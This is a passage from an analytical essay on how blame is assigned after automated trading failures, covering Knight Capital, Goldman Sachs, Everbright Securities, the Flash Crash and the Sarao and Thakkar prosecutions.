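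Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the system was still trading. In an attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This left the old code running on those servers too, so further customer orders activated Power Peg there and the fault spread from one server to all eight. The SEC does not say when in the 45 minutes this happened or how much it added to the loss.

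The consultant McCallum (2023), in *The origins of an incident*, writes that a "responsible, reasonable tech team" would have made the same repair. That seems right, because when a system breaks on the day of a new release, the release is the obvious thing to suspect. The repair looks foolish only to someone who knows that just the eighth server was malfunctioning, and nothing in the order suggests that the team knew this.

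### The technician and the missing second check

The SEC described the technician's role in one sentence, without giving a name or mentioning carelessness. It then turned to Knight, where no second technician reviewed the installation and no written procedure required a review, although other groups in the firm had written procedures for installing code. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident.

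The blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (jrvarma.in) ranks the missing review third among Knight's failures and calls it "perhaps least egregious". There is a good case for that ranking, because a second technician might have missed the same server, while a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it could have caught the fault whatever its cause. Knight had no such control, no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and no firm-wide limit that would automatically stop orders.

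Knight had already suffered a smaller loss, of nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test after real trading began on Monday. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) objects to this way of explaining accidents. It draws on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who holds that listing what people "could or should have done" does not explain why they acted as they did. This is a fair criticism of the "simple double-check", which looks simple partly because we know what it would have found. It is also a problem for the control test, which depends on what people could have done. But the test is for judging whether blame is fair, and it is hard to see how anyone could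 judge that without considering whether the person had an alternative. Dekker's warning still helps guard against hindsight when applying the test.

### What Knight's chief executive said

Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, was quicker to talk about the people involved. "You cannot keep people from doing stupid things," he told Bloomberg Television the day after the failure, as Rexrode reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012). He added that this was what happened "when you have a culture of risk". According to InvestmentNews' *Knight has 'all hands on deck' after $440 million bug* (2012), he also blamed "a bug, but a large bug". (Knight's first estimate of the loss was $440 million.)

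In September Joyce told an investor conference that there was no reason to put a firm at risk because "some knucklehead or series of knuckleheads" there had made a big mistake. He was arguing that firms should be able to undo erroneous trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). He did not name anyone or say that he meant technical staff, and "series of knuckleheads" could include managers. Even so, he described the failure as individual stupidity, although the firm had not asked for a second check. Anyone at Knight who knew which technician had installed the code could easily conclude that the remark included that person.

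Public blame, however, fell mostly on Joyce and the firm. He was an easy target because a few months earlier he had loudly criticized the Nasdaq exchange over technical problems in Facebook's stock market debut. CNNMoney's *Knight's trading glitch* (2012) put Knight on a list of the year's dumbest moments in business and reminded readers of that criticism. Elish expects early blame to fall on the nearest operator, but here the press blamed the firm's most senior person, who was also the one giving interviews.

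It did Joyce little visible harm. He stayed for another eleven months and resigned in July 2013, just after Knight merged with a rival, Getco. The new chief executive publicly thanked him for his leadership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013). Flanagan (2014), in *Lifetime Achievement*, a trade-press tribute, called him "ultimately accountable" for the company's near-collapse and praised his response.

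Steven Sadoff, who ran Knight's technology and operations, also moved, but he kept a senior job. Finextra's *Humbled Knight seeks new CTO and operational risk manager* described him as "moved aside" to build up other parts of the business. WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital Moves Ahead with C-Level Shakeup* quoted Joyce as saying that Knight wanted a single executive to be responsible for financial, operational and technology risk. The move could have been a demotion, a sensible reorganization or both.

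The SEC fined Knight $12 million, censured it and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. In its order, the SEC also faulted a certificate that the chief executive had signed under that rule, but named only the firm as a respondent.

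Investors also sued. According to *Knight Capital Group, Inc*, a summary by Saxena White, one of the law firms involved, their complaint alleged that Knight had lacked basic risk controls while telling investors that its risk management was sound. Law360's *Fernandez v. Knight Capital Group, Inc. et al* (2012), a case-tracking page, records that a judge gave preliminary approval in March 2015 to a $13 million settlement, which Knight's successor company was to pay. Shareholders had already lost far more than that when the share price fell by 75% in two days, and Knight had needed a $400 million rescue to survive.

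The published record does not show what happened to the technician.

### Goldman Sachs and the lifted blocks

Goldman's failure a year later involved options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price. The bank's system tried to match customers' orders with the bank's own "axes", statements that it might be willing to trade on certain terms. An axe was supposed to stay inside the system unless it matched a customer's order. On 20 August 2013 a configuration error turned thousands of axes into live orders, each priced at $1.

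According to the SEC (2015), Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening.

Two sets of automatic checks could have limited the damage. The first compared each order's price with the market, but Goldman had set its limits unreasonably wide for the hours before the opening. Limits like those it used during the day would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. The second, a set of circuit breakers, blocked outgoing messages when there were too many in a short time. These worked, but an employee could lift them alone, which made them little more than a soft block for that employee. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the SEC's order, says that the employee lifted them by hand repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes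 after it.

The employee worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. Goldman had switched to the new software the day before without telling the unit, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015), and the employee lifted the blocks without authorization from the options traders. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that he believed he had the authority and that no one objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the circuit breakers and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand those policies.

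Goldman lost $38 million, but it could have lost $500 million, more than Knight did, if the exchanges had not cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under rules for obvious errors. Knight got much less help. Rexrode reported that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the affected stocks. A large loss presumably makes people more eager to find a culprit, yet the size of both losses depended partly on exchange rules that no technician or monitoring employee could influence.

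Goldman appears to have acted quickly against staff. Less than a week after the error, the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the bank had put four senior technology specialists on administrative leave. LaCapra and Frankel repeated that report in *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* without confirming it, and Goldman did not confirm it to the trade press either.

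Advanced Trading's opinion piece *Did Goldman Sachs Really Have to Discipline 4 IT Workers* asked why the bank had not also disciplined the directors and executives who kept its technology budget tight. The author could hardly recall another big systems failure that had led to such immediate discipline. He gave no evidence that a small budget had caused the error, but his point about timing is good. If the report was right, Goldman removed the four workers nearly two years before the SEC published its findings.

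The SEC fined Goldman $7 million in June 2015, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then all the employees directly involved had left or been put on leave, according to an unnamed source who ThinkAdvisor said had direct knowledge of the matter.

### Who was nearest, and what they could control

Elish's argument depends on there being a nearest operator, and at Citigroup that was clearly the trader. Traders hardly appear in the SEC's account of what went wrong at Knight. The technician was the last person who could easily have prevented the failure, but only before the market opened. During the failure, the people closest to it were the technology team and the senior staff watching the positions grow. At Goldman the nearest person was the Mission Control employee, who supervised the software much as a trader might but had a different job.

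Knight's technician had the authority to copy the code to all eight servers and apparently enough time, since the installation began five days before the launch. Checking a list of servers would have revealed the one without the new code. But the SEC does not describe the technician's tools, or say whether those tools reported an error or whether the technician knew that Power Peg was still there. McCallum notes that firms do sometimes miss a server, usually causing a minor annoyance at worst. The technician could therefore have avoided the omission but probably could not have foreseen consequences on this scale. It is reasonable to blame the technician for the incomplete installation, but much less so for the $460 million loss.

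The staff who responded had about three times as long as the Citigroup trader took to cancel. They lacked the information to find the cause, but they could have disconnected SMARS from the market without knowing it, which is the best argument for blaming them. However, disconnecting would have disrupted trading for the customers relying on SMARS, which handled at least 1% of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC says that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and Knight had given them none. Even six weeks later, Joyce was warning that there were things to consider "before you just hit the big red button". If the chief executive still found the decision delicate, Knight could hardly expect a technician to make it alone within minutes.

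The senior staff are harder to excuse than the technology team, because they knew at the open that the positions were abnormal and presumably had more authority to stop trading. The order leaves out who they were, what they asked the team to do and how soon anyone suggested disconnecting, so we cannot judge any of them individually.

Knight's managers as a group had the most control. They had nine years to delete Power Peg, seven years to test it after moving the counter, and ten months after the October 2011 loss to look for weaknesses elsewhere. They may not have known that SMARS could fail in this way, but that was partly because the firm's reviews of its controls never covered a malfunction in SMARS. By Devitt's standard, that kind of ignorance is no excuse. But the managers probably changed over those years. Those who left Power Peg on the servers in 2003 may have been gone long before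 2012, when the people running the department may never have heard of it.

The Goldman employee could have limited the damage simply by leaving the blocks in place. He lifted them more than once, and each new block was another reason to call the options desk first. But the circuit breakers responded to the number of messages, not their prices, so a block alone did not show that the orders were wrong. Nobody had told his unit about the software change, and knowing about it might have made him suspicious. He also misunderstood his own authority, which was partly Goldman's fault. He deserves some blame for lifting the blocks without asking, but none for the $1 prices or the loose price checks.

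### Discipline that the fines do not show

A fine on the firm puts the blame on the organization that could have afforded better controls. In Knight's case, the SEC also published a fairer account of the failure than Joyce had offered. But a regulator that brings no case against an individual has little reason to publish what the employer did to its staff. The SEC considered Knight's "remedial acts" when it accepted the settlement, but its order does not list them, so readers cannot tell from it whether Knight dismissed the technician.

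Reports of discipline at Goldman come from unnamed sources and are too vague to test Elish's idea properly. The four specialists were reportedly senior, so they may have been responsible for the faulty software or the weak checks, and putting them on leave could have been fair. Or they may just have been working on the upgrade at the time. It is also unclear whether the Mission Control employee was one of them. The later claim that everyone "directly involved" had gone or was on leave is more worrying, because people who configure software and lift blocks are directly involved in a way that people who approve policies are not. If Goldman drew the line there, the bank publicly accepted responsibility for its controls while the staff closest to the error lost their jobs or were put on leave.

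A regulator could require the firm to report which roles it had disciplined and why, without naming anyone, and publish that report with the fine. Readers could then compare the people who lost their jobs with the people who could have prevented the failure. Charging technicians would be a poor way to reveal this, since it would add a public penalty to whatever their employer had already done.

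## Everbright Securities, 2013: managers banned from the market

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) banned four managers at Everbright Securities, a large state-controlled broker in Shanghai, from the securities industry for life after a software failure, whereas the SEC penalized nobody at Knight. On 16 August 2013, four days before Goldman's error, Everbright's software bought 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) of shares by mistake. That afternoon, before the public knew why prices had risen, the firm protected itself by betting that they would fall. The CSRC treated those bets as insider trading, which means trading on important information that the public lacks.

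Much of the argument over whether Everbright's managers deserved their punishment depends on whether they were punished for causing the failure or for their response to it hours later. The distinction matters because a person can have much more control over the response.

### Two seconds of unintended orders

The mistaken purchases came from Everbright's strategic investment department, which traded with the firm's own money. It looked for small price differences between exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose units trade like shares, and the shares the funds hold. When the shares were cheaper, the department could buy them, exchange them for units in the fund and sell the units at a profit.

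Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case on the firm's weak internal controls, reproduces Everbright's own report of the morning's events. The trader had a limit of 80 million yuan for the day and sent three groups of orders, at 9:41, 10:13 and 11:02, none worth more than 2 million yuan. At 11:05:08 a defect in the program that generated orders produced 26,082 more orders within two seconds. The program that sent orders to the exchange should have checked them against the money available, but did not do so properly for market orders, which accept the prices on offer. The exchange therefore received orders for 23.4 billion yuan of shares, nearly 300 times the trader's limit.

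As with Citigroup's basket, each order looked acceptable by itself. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, every order complied with the exchange's rules on price and size. To the exchange's computers, 7 billion yuan of purchases from Everbright looked much the same as 100,000 of the broker's customers each spending 70,000 yuan.

By 11:07 the Shanghai Composite Index was 5.96% above its previous close. The gain shrank to about 1% by 11:15, then grew again to more than 3% by the lunch break at 11:30. Rumours spread in the meantime, some about favourable reforms, so other investors may well have bought shares because of a rise that had no real cause.

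The trader noticed the abnormal purchases at 11:07, about when the exchange telephoned, and quickly cancelled orders, shut down the order generator and told the head of the department. This use of a kill function came too late to undo the purchases. It probably had little effect on the unfilled orders either, because that type of order automatically cancels any part that cannot be filled at once.

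CNNMoney (2013) reported that many observers first suspected a "fat finger", or typing error, and the incident's Chinese nickname also suggests one. The CSRC's initial check found a design flaw and no human error. NAFMII (2013), a Chinese financial industry association, reported that finding under a headline that still called the incident "fat finger trading".

Everbright had designed the order generator itself and bought the other program from a supplier. WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* says that the CSRC initially looked at whether the supplier was at fault. The supplier said it had done what its contract required. According to press reports that Zhang repeats, inspectors found that Everbright's programmers had altered the trading system overnight after the failure, possibly to put the blame on the supplier rather than the trader.

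### An hour to decide

Everbright now owned 7.27 billion yuan of shares it did not want. It could not sell them right away, because Chinese investors had to wait until the next trading day to sell shares they had bought. The Shanghai exchange also let the trades stand, so Everbright did not get the help that Goldman got.

The firm could get around the waiting rule by exchanging the shares for ETF units and selling those the same day, or by selling index futures, a position that would gain if the market fell. The trader had begun selling futures before lunch, following a company rule that required hedging (offsetting the risk) when a system failure caused abnormal trading. The firm counted 253 contracts sold that morning, while a press account of the CSRC's findings gave 235.

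Between about 11:40 and 12:40, four managers agreed to go much further. They were Xu Haoming, the firm's president; Yang Chizhong, the assistant president who oversaw the trading department; Shen Shiguang, the head of planning and finance; and Yang Jianbo, the head of the trading department. They assigned Yang Jianbo to carry out the plan.

By its own account, the exchange was meanwhile pressing the firm for an explanation. At noon Everbright staff told the exchange that something might be wrong with their trading system. The exchange then called and texted the board secretary, Mei Jian, urging him to make an announcement. At 12:42 Everbright asked for trading in its own shares to be suspended because of a significant event it had not announced. According to Zhang's timeline, Mei publicly dismissed reports of a 7-billion-yuan error as groundless at the same minute.

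Over the afternoon the department sold about 1.89 billion yuan of ETF units and 6,877 futures contracts, roughly 27 times as many as the trader had sold before lunch. Everbright published its first notice at 14:19 according to the exchange, or 14:24 according to Zhang. By then the index was back almost exactly at the previous day's close.

Small investors who had bought during the surge had to hold their shares over the weekend, and most had too little money to use the ETF route. The exchange acknowledged that large investors could escape a fall in ways that small investors could not. Everbright was one of those large investors, and on 16 August it also knew that the surge was a mistake.

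### The penalties

The CSRC announced its penalties on 30 August 2013 and finalized them in November, after hearing Everbright's response. The regulator found that the firm had broken rules on internal controls, traded on inside information and misled the public. According to Shanghai Daily's *Everbright slapped with record fine* (2013), it did not find market manipulation, because the surge came from design flaws.

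CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reports that the hedges earned 87.2 million yuan. The CSRC confiscated this profit and added a fine of five times that amount, bringing the total to 523.3 million yuan, a record for the regulator. It also barred the firm from trading with its own money, except in fixed-income products. The fine was therefore based on the profit from the hedges, not on how far the software had moved the market. The total penalty was much larger than the 194 million yuan that Everbright said it had lost through the failure, according to Zhou (2013) in *A Dishonest Mistake*.

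Five people also received penalties:

| Person | Post | Fine | Ban | Job by early September 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Haoming | President | 600,000 yuan | Life | Resigned |
| Yang Chizhong | Assistant president | 600,000 yuan | Life | Resigned |
| Shen Shiguang | Head of planning and finance | 600,000 yuan | Life | No reported change |
| Yang Jianbo | Head of the trading department | 600,000 yuan | Life | Suspended |
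| Mei Jian | Board secretary | 200,000 yuan | None reported | Resigned |

FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine* reports that Mei was fined for misleading information about the errors. The four bans were for insider trading. A CSRC spokesman said in China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013) that "Everbright Securities should have halted trading" until investors knew the real reason for the market's movement. The trader, who had been closest to the software, does not appear among those penalized. According to the press account Zhang gives, the CSRC did not count the trader's morning hedges as insider trading.

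The CSRC also said investors who lost money could sue the broker, and at least one did, according to Shanghai Daily's *Insider trading lawsuit filed against Everbright*. That claim was against the firm, so it is not evidence that the staff served as a liability sink.

### Yang Jianbo's lawsuit

In February 2014 Yang Jianbo sued the CSRC in Beijing to overturn his fine and ban. He said he had become a scapegoat for the leaders concerned. NTD, an outlet hostile to the Chinese government, repeated the claim in its broadcast *【禁聞】「光大烏龍指」主角楊劍波成了誰的替罪羊?* (2014).

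Asian Legal Business reported two of Yang's legal arguments. One was that a trading error is not inside information. A typical insider knows something about a company, such as a coming takeover, whereas Yang knew about his own firm's orders. A general theory of securities trading in Miao (2025), *利用证券未公开信息交易的统一规制论*, would help him. Miao argues that traders may use undisclosed information about their own trades, and that the wrong occurs when employees exploit it without authority. Everbright's managers, however, were trading for the firm. The theory is harder to apply here because Everbright's mistake explained why the whole market had just jumped by 6%, and an ordinary investor's private plans do not usually explain such a move.

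Yang also argued that the hedging followed his department's normal strategy and was not an exceptional response to the error. The company rule, as Zhang quotes it, partly supports him because it required hedging after a system failure, but it did not tell anyone to hedge before informing the public. The trades are also difficult to describe as routine because the president and three other managers agreed on them during their lunch break.

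Yang's remaining defence was that officials knew. His court filing said he had reported the incident to the CSRC's Shanghai branch and the stock exchange before ordering the hedges, according to *Former Everbright exec goes to court* (Cai, 2014). He went further in a magazine interview, saying he had told officials he would make the hedging trades, Shanghai Daily's *CSRC faces lawsuit to revoke penalty* reported. The Shanghai exchange replied that his comments about it had "many inaccuracies", and the futures exchange also disputed his claims, Asian Legal Business reported. The Shanghai exchange's published timeline confirms contact with the firm from 11:07, but mentions only demands for an explanation and an announcement. The exchange had its own conduct to defend, so the omission of the hedges from its timeline does not settle whether officials knew about them. Even if Yang was right, telling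 officials did not help the investors on the other side of the trades.

The Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court ruled against Yang on 26 December 2014 (Cai, 2014, *Court rejects plea against CSRC decision*). The Beijing Higher People's Court later upheld that ruling. Yang called the result "no surprise" and said he would continue to appeal, according to Shanghai Daily's *Court rejects appeal of former Everbright Securities executive against regulator*. Because the courts left the penalty in place, they must at least have accepted that an undisclosed trading error could count as inside information. The press reports do not give the judges' reasons, so they do not show how the courts answered Yang's point about the officials. Shanghai Daily called the penalty a "conviction", though it was a regulator's decision, not a criminal verdict.

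### Control over the failure and over the response

The trader does not meet the control test for the software failure. Nothing suggests that the trader knew about either defect, and nobody can stop 26,082 orders in two seconds. Blaming the trader for the surge would have created a moral crumple zone of the kind Elish describes. Early talk of a fat-finger error pointed to the trader, but two days later the CSRC found no human error, which probably helped the trader avoid blame.

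The managers had more control over the software, but only before the failure. Yang Jianbo and Yang Chizhong ran the department and presumably could have insisted on a hard block that worked for market orders. Everbright signed the contract for the order-sending program on 1 February 2013, so they had months to test it. Someone set the 80-million-yuan limit before trading began that morning, and the managers may have assumed that the software would enforce it. We don't know whether anyone had warned them otherwise, so the published facts support blaming them for weak supervision but not for knowingly running a dangerous system.

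Blame for the hedging is much easier to assign. The managers, who included the firm's president, knew about the mistaken purchases and had about an hour to talk. They could also have told the public before hedging. In the notice it eventually published, Everbright disclosed little more than that the department had had a problem with its arbitrage system and was looking into it. The firm had told the exchange almost as much at noon, an hour before trading resumed.

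Waiting would have exposed the firm to a large loss, because an announcement could have driven down the value of the shares before it had hedged anything. A 5% fall would have cost it more than 360 million yuan. This explains why the managers acted as they did, but they could still have waited. Mei could also have declined to comment until he knew more, which would have cost less.

A better defence rests on Porter and colleagues' condition that people must reasonably be able to foresee what they are blamed for. The exchange called the incident the first extreme case since China's capital market began, and the managers had a company rule in favour of hedging. They may not have realized that the CSRC would call the hedging insider trading. However, they could easily foresee that the people buying from them did not know what they knew. The novelty of the case is more a reason for a lighter penalty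 than for no penalty.

The CSRC's sanctions mostly fit the view that it punished individuals for a decision they controlled. The regulator based the bans on the hedging, spared the trader and reportedly left the morning's hedges out of the insider-trading finding. The four managers were not a moral crumple zone in this respect, because no machine made the decision to hedge for them.

The employer's discipline fits the other view better, that individuals took the public blame for a system failure. By 22 August, more than a week before the CSRC announced its finding of insider trading, Everbright had suspended Yang Jianbo and Xu had resigned. Caixin's *Everbright President Resigns after Trading Mistake* (2013) identified Yang as the head of the department that had sent the erroneous orders. The firm had already disclosed the hedges by then, so they may have contributed to both departures, but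 outsiders would naturally have seen two managers losing their positions over the surge. Market commentators also criticized Xu for lacking practical experience in finance, which concerned his fitness to run a broker more than anything he decided that lunchtime.

Yang Jianbo's complaint is more convincing as an objection to the size of his penalty than to the finding against him. He took part in the decision and directed the trades, so he was responsible for them. But Xu had the most authority to delay the hedging or order an announcement, and the CSRC gave both men the same fine and lifetime ban.

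## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the case against Navinder Sarao

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about twenty. No news explained the fall, which became known as the Flash Crash. Many people at first suspected a hedge fund or a high-speed trading firm, but the following week attention turned to an ordinary fund manager that had used an algorithm to sell billions of dollars of futures. In 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded for himself from his parents' home in west London, and news outlets began calling him the man who caused the crash.

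Sarao had no employer to pay a fine in his place. He also decided what his program would do, which gave him more control over it than the Citigroup trader or Knight's technician had over their firms' software. He admitted spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade. It is much harder to determine whether his spoofing caused the crash.

### A sell order tied to trading volume

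The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint staff report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures markets. MarketWatch published an edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The official report centres on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the waiting buy orders for E-minis were worth less than half of what they had been that morning. At 2:32 a fund manager, which the report does not name, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect shares it owned against a fall. It chose an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. It could instead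 have asked a broker to arrange one large trade, or entered the orders by hand.

If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, this algorithm would try to sell 900 in the next. If 50,000 traded, it would try to sell 4,500. Heavier trading would therefore speed up its selling, even if the increase came from traders trying to exit their positions.

The rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much at any time. They bought some of the fund manager's contracts, then began selling, and were soon passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Each trade added to the volume the algorithm was following, but almost none brought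 in a buyer who would hold the contracts.

By then the waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to climb. Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically, and a few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

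The fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling until 2:51. Like Citigroup's algorithm, it followed its settings. The person who chose those settings also had a safer method available. Within the previous year, the same company had sold 75,000 contracts using manual orders and algorithms that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes for this one.

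Under the control test, whoever chose the algorithm could have prevented the rapid selling. They had the authority to pick a slower method and could see that the market was already falling, but they could not know how other firms' programs would react. It is unclear whether anyone at the company watched the order or tried to stop it. But 13 minutes passed between the order's launch and the market's low point, nearly as long as the Citigroup trader took to cancel.

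### The fund manager and the high-speed firms

The week after the crash, Reuters' *Waddell is Mystery Trader in Market Plunge* used an internal document from the exchange's parent company to identify the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager based in Kansas. Many had suspected a hedge fund or high-frequency trader. Waddell said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. When the official report came out in October, MarketWatch wrote that the firm had been "widely blamed".

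Some writers blamed the software more than the firm. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the sell algorithm the "face of evil" behind the crash. The Los Angeles Times (2010) wrote that the trade relied on an algorithm "with no human participation". This is misleading, because somebody at the company chose an algorithm with no price limit. The trade columnist Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, did mention a trader but was forgiving, calling the trade inopportune and saying it "could have happened to anyone".

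This fits poorly with the prediction drawn from Elish's cases that a trader risks being blamed when an algorithm correctly carries out a bad instruction. The press had a firm's name and an algorithm to blame, and seems to have had little interest in finding the employee. Waddell may have disciplined someone privately, but there is no mention of this in the published accounts.

Themis Trading, a broker critical of high-frequency trading, put the blame back on the fast firms. Using the regulators' figures, it calculated that about 424,000 E-minis traded in the four worst minutes, and argued that this frantic pace made Waddell's 9% algorithm finish so quickly. The arithmetic is persuasive, since 9% of 424,000 is about 38,000 contracts. But it doesn't clear Waddell, because an algorithm with a price limit could have stopped selling however much the other firms traded.

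The high-frequency firms had little reason to know about Waddell's 9% rule, and Waddell could not see their trading rules. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded that there was "no one culprit". His conclusion fits the view that market crashes are accidents of tightly linked systems, but it gives an angry public nobody in particular to blame.

### The charges against Sarao

On 21 April 2015 the CFTC and the Justice Department announced their cases against Sarao. According to FIA (2015), they said he had used a modified version of commercially available software and had also entered orders by hand.

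His layering program placed sell orders above the market, typically for 600 contracts at each of four prices. Orders that far from the current price were unlikely to trade, but other traders could see them and might expect heavy selling. If they lowered their prices, Sarao could buy cheaply. According to the CFTC's civil complaint (2015), he also placed orders for 188 or 289 contracts by hand and quickly cancelled them, sometimes to strengthen the program's effect.

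He used both methods on 6 May 2010. The criminal complaint, which BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* reproduces, alleged that his offers made up 20 to 29% of all waiting sell orders for E-minis while the program ran. He also placed 135 of the manual orders and cancelled 132. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the government said he earned almost $900,000 that day.

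A grand jury indicted Sarao on 22 counts, which carried a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. He spent four months in a London jail, and Britain extradited him in November 2016. Two days later he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted placing thousands of orders between 2009 and 2014 that he did not intend to trade, and making at least $12.8 million from the scheme.

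In January 2020, the judge sentenced Sarao to the time he had already served and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked the judge to spare him more time in prison because of his "extraordinary cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* describes him showing investigators how to spot manipulation in trading records.

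The case against Sarao did not settle what caused the crash, which the Justice Department's summary of his plea does not mention. Congress did not make spoofing a specific crime until the summer of 2010, so the spoofing charge could not cover his orders on 6 May, although the wire fraud charge could. A prosecutor can prove either crime without showing that it caused the market to collapse.

### Did the spoofing cause the crash?

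The CFTC alleged that Sarao "contributed" to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which in turn contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. This claim was more cautious than the headlines and fell well short of calling him the sole cause. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes a declaration in which the agency's expert, the finance professor Terence Hendershott, reached a similar conclusion.

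*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a draft study of every order in the E-mini market at millisecond intervals, found that sell orders outnumbered buy orders by far more than usual in the half hour before the crash. The excess was in orders some distance from the current price, where Sarao's program placed its orders. The CFTC valued his selling pressure at close to $200 million, a substantial amount in a market that was losing its buyers.

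Aldrich and colleagues nevertheless think it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash. Using data from 34 trading days, they measured how the price moved in the five seconds after the balance of orders changed. Adding 2,400 sell orders at the distances Sarao typically used was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of 1%). The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the crash. The researchers also found only tiny effects when they used a second statistical model to track them for about two minutes.

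They also found similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May, when Sarao was apparently using the same program but the market did not crash. Waddell's order, however, was unusual. They argued, as the regulators had in 2010, that this order and the unsettled market were enough to explain the crash.

The timing is hard to interpret. According to the complaint, the layering program ran until 1:40 p.m., apparently in Chicago time, which would be 2:40 in New York and about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. If Sarao's orders were holding the price down, removing them should have eased the decline. But buyers who had left because of the imbalance might not have come back within a minute, and he was still placing some orders by hand.

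The study has weaknesses too. Its 34-day average may be a poor guide to the few minutes when a market is close to collapse, because a small push could matter much more then. The effect of orders at Sarao's usual distances was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash. The study suggests that he happened to be busy on a day when something else drove prices down. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if his orders mattered only on that day. The study also acknowledges that it cannot rule out the possibility that programs reacted to distant orders and scared other traders away. The researchers were still examining whether delayed price reports had made traders withdraw, and they called that idea preliminary.

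Sarao may have made a fragile market slightly worse, but the evidence doesn't support calling him the cause. Even if the crash would not have happened without him, Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. This matters because Porter and colleagues hold people responsible only for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen. Sarao could foresee that his orders would mislead other traders, since that was their purpose, but the previous weeks had given him no reason to expect a crash.

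Fortune (2016) summarized the study as showing that Sarao "probably didn't, and couldn't" have caused the crash. Four years later, LBC still stated as fact that he had, in the headline *'Hound of Hounslow' trader Navinder Sarao, who caused 2010 flash crash* (2020).

### The programmer who went on trial

Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, developed software for Sarao in 2011, after the crash, so Thakkar's work could not have contributed to it. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted Thakkar on one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*.

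Sarao testified for the government at Thakkar's trial in April 2019, under his plea deal. FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of spoofing secures partial acquittal* reported that Sarao denied he and Thakkar had agreed to spoof. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy for lack of evidence of an agreement. The remaining counts accused Thakkar of aiding and abetting. To prove them, the prosecution had to show that he knew or had reason to know what Sarao was doing with the software, and that he gave substantial help, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019).

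The jury could not agree, with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquitting Thakkar, and prosecutors decided not to try him again, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). In August 2020, the parties to the CFTC's separate civil case asked the court to dismiss the claims against him permanently, and his company accepted an injunction and agreed to pay $72,600 (Rosen, 2020).

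Thakkar could have refused to build the tool, so he had some control over whether it existed. The trial concerned what he knew about its purpose, and the government failed to persuade most of the jury. He still spent two and a half years as a defendant over another man's trading. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law advised others who supply traders with technology to prepare to defend themselves when their customers misbehave.

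### Michael Coscia's decoy

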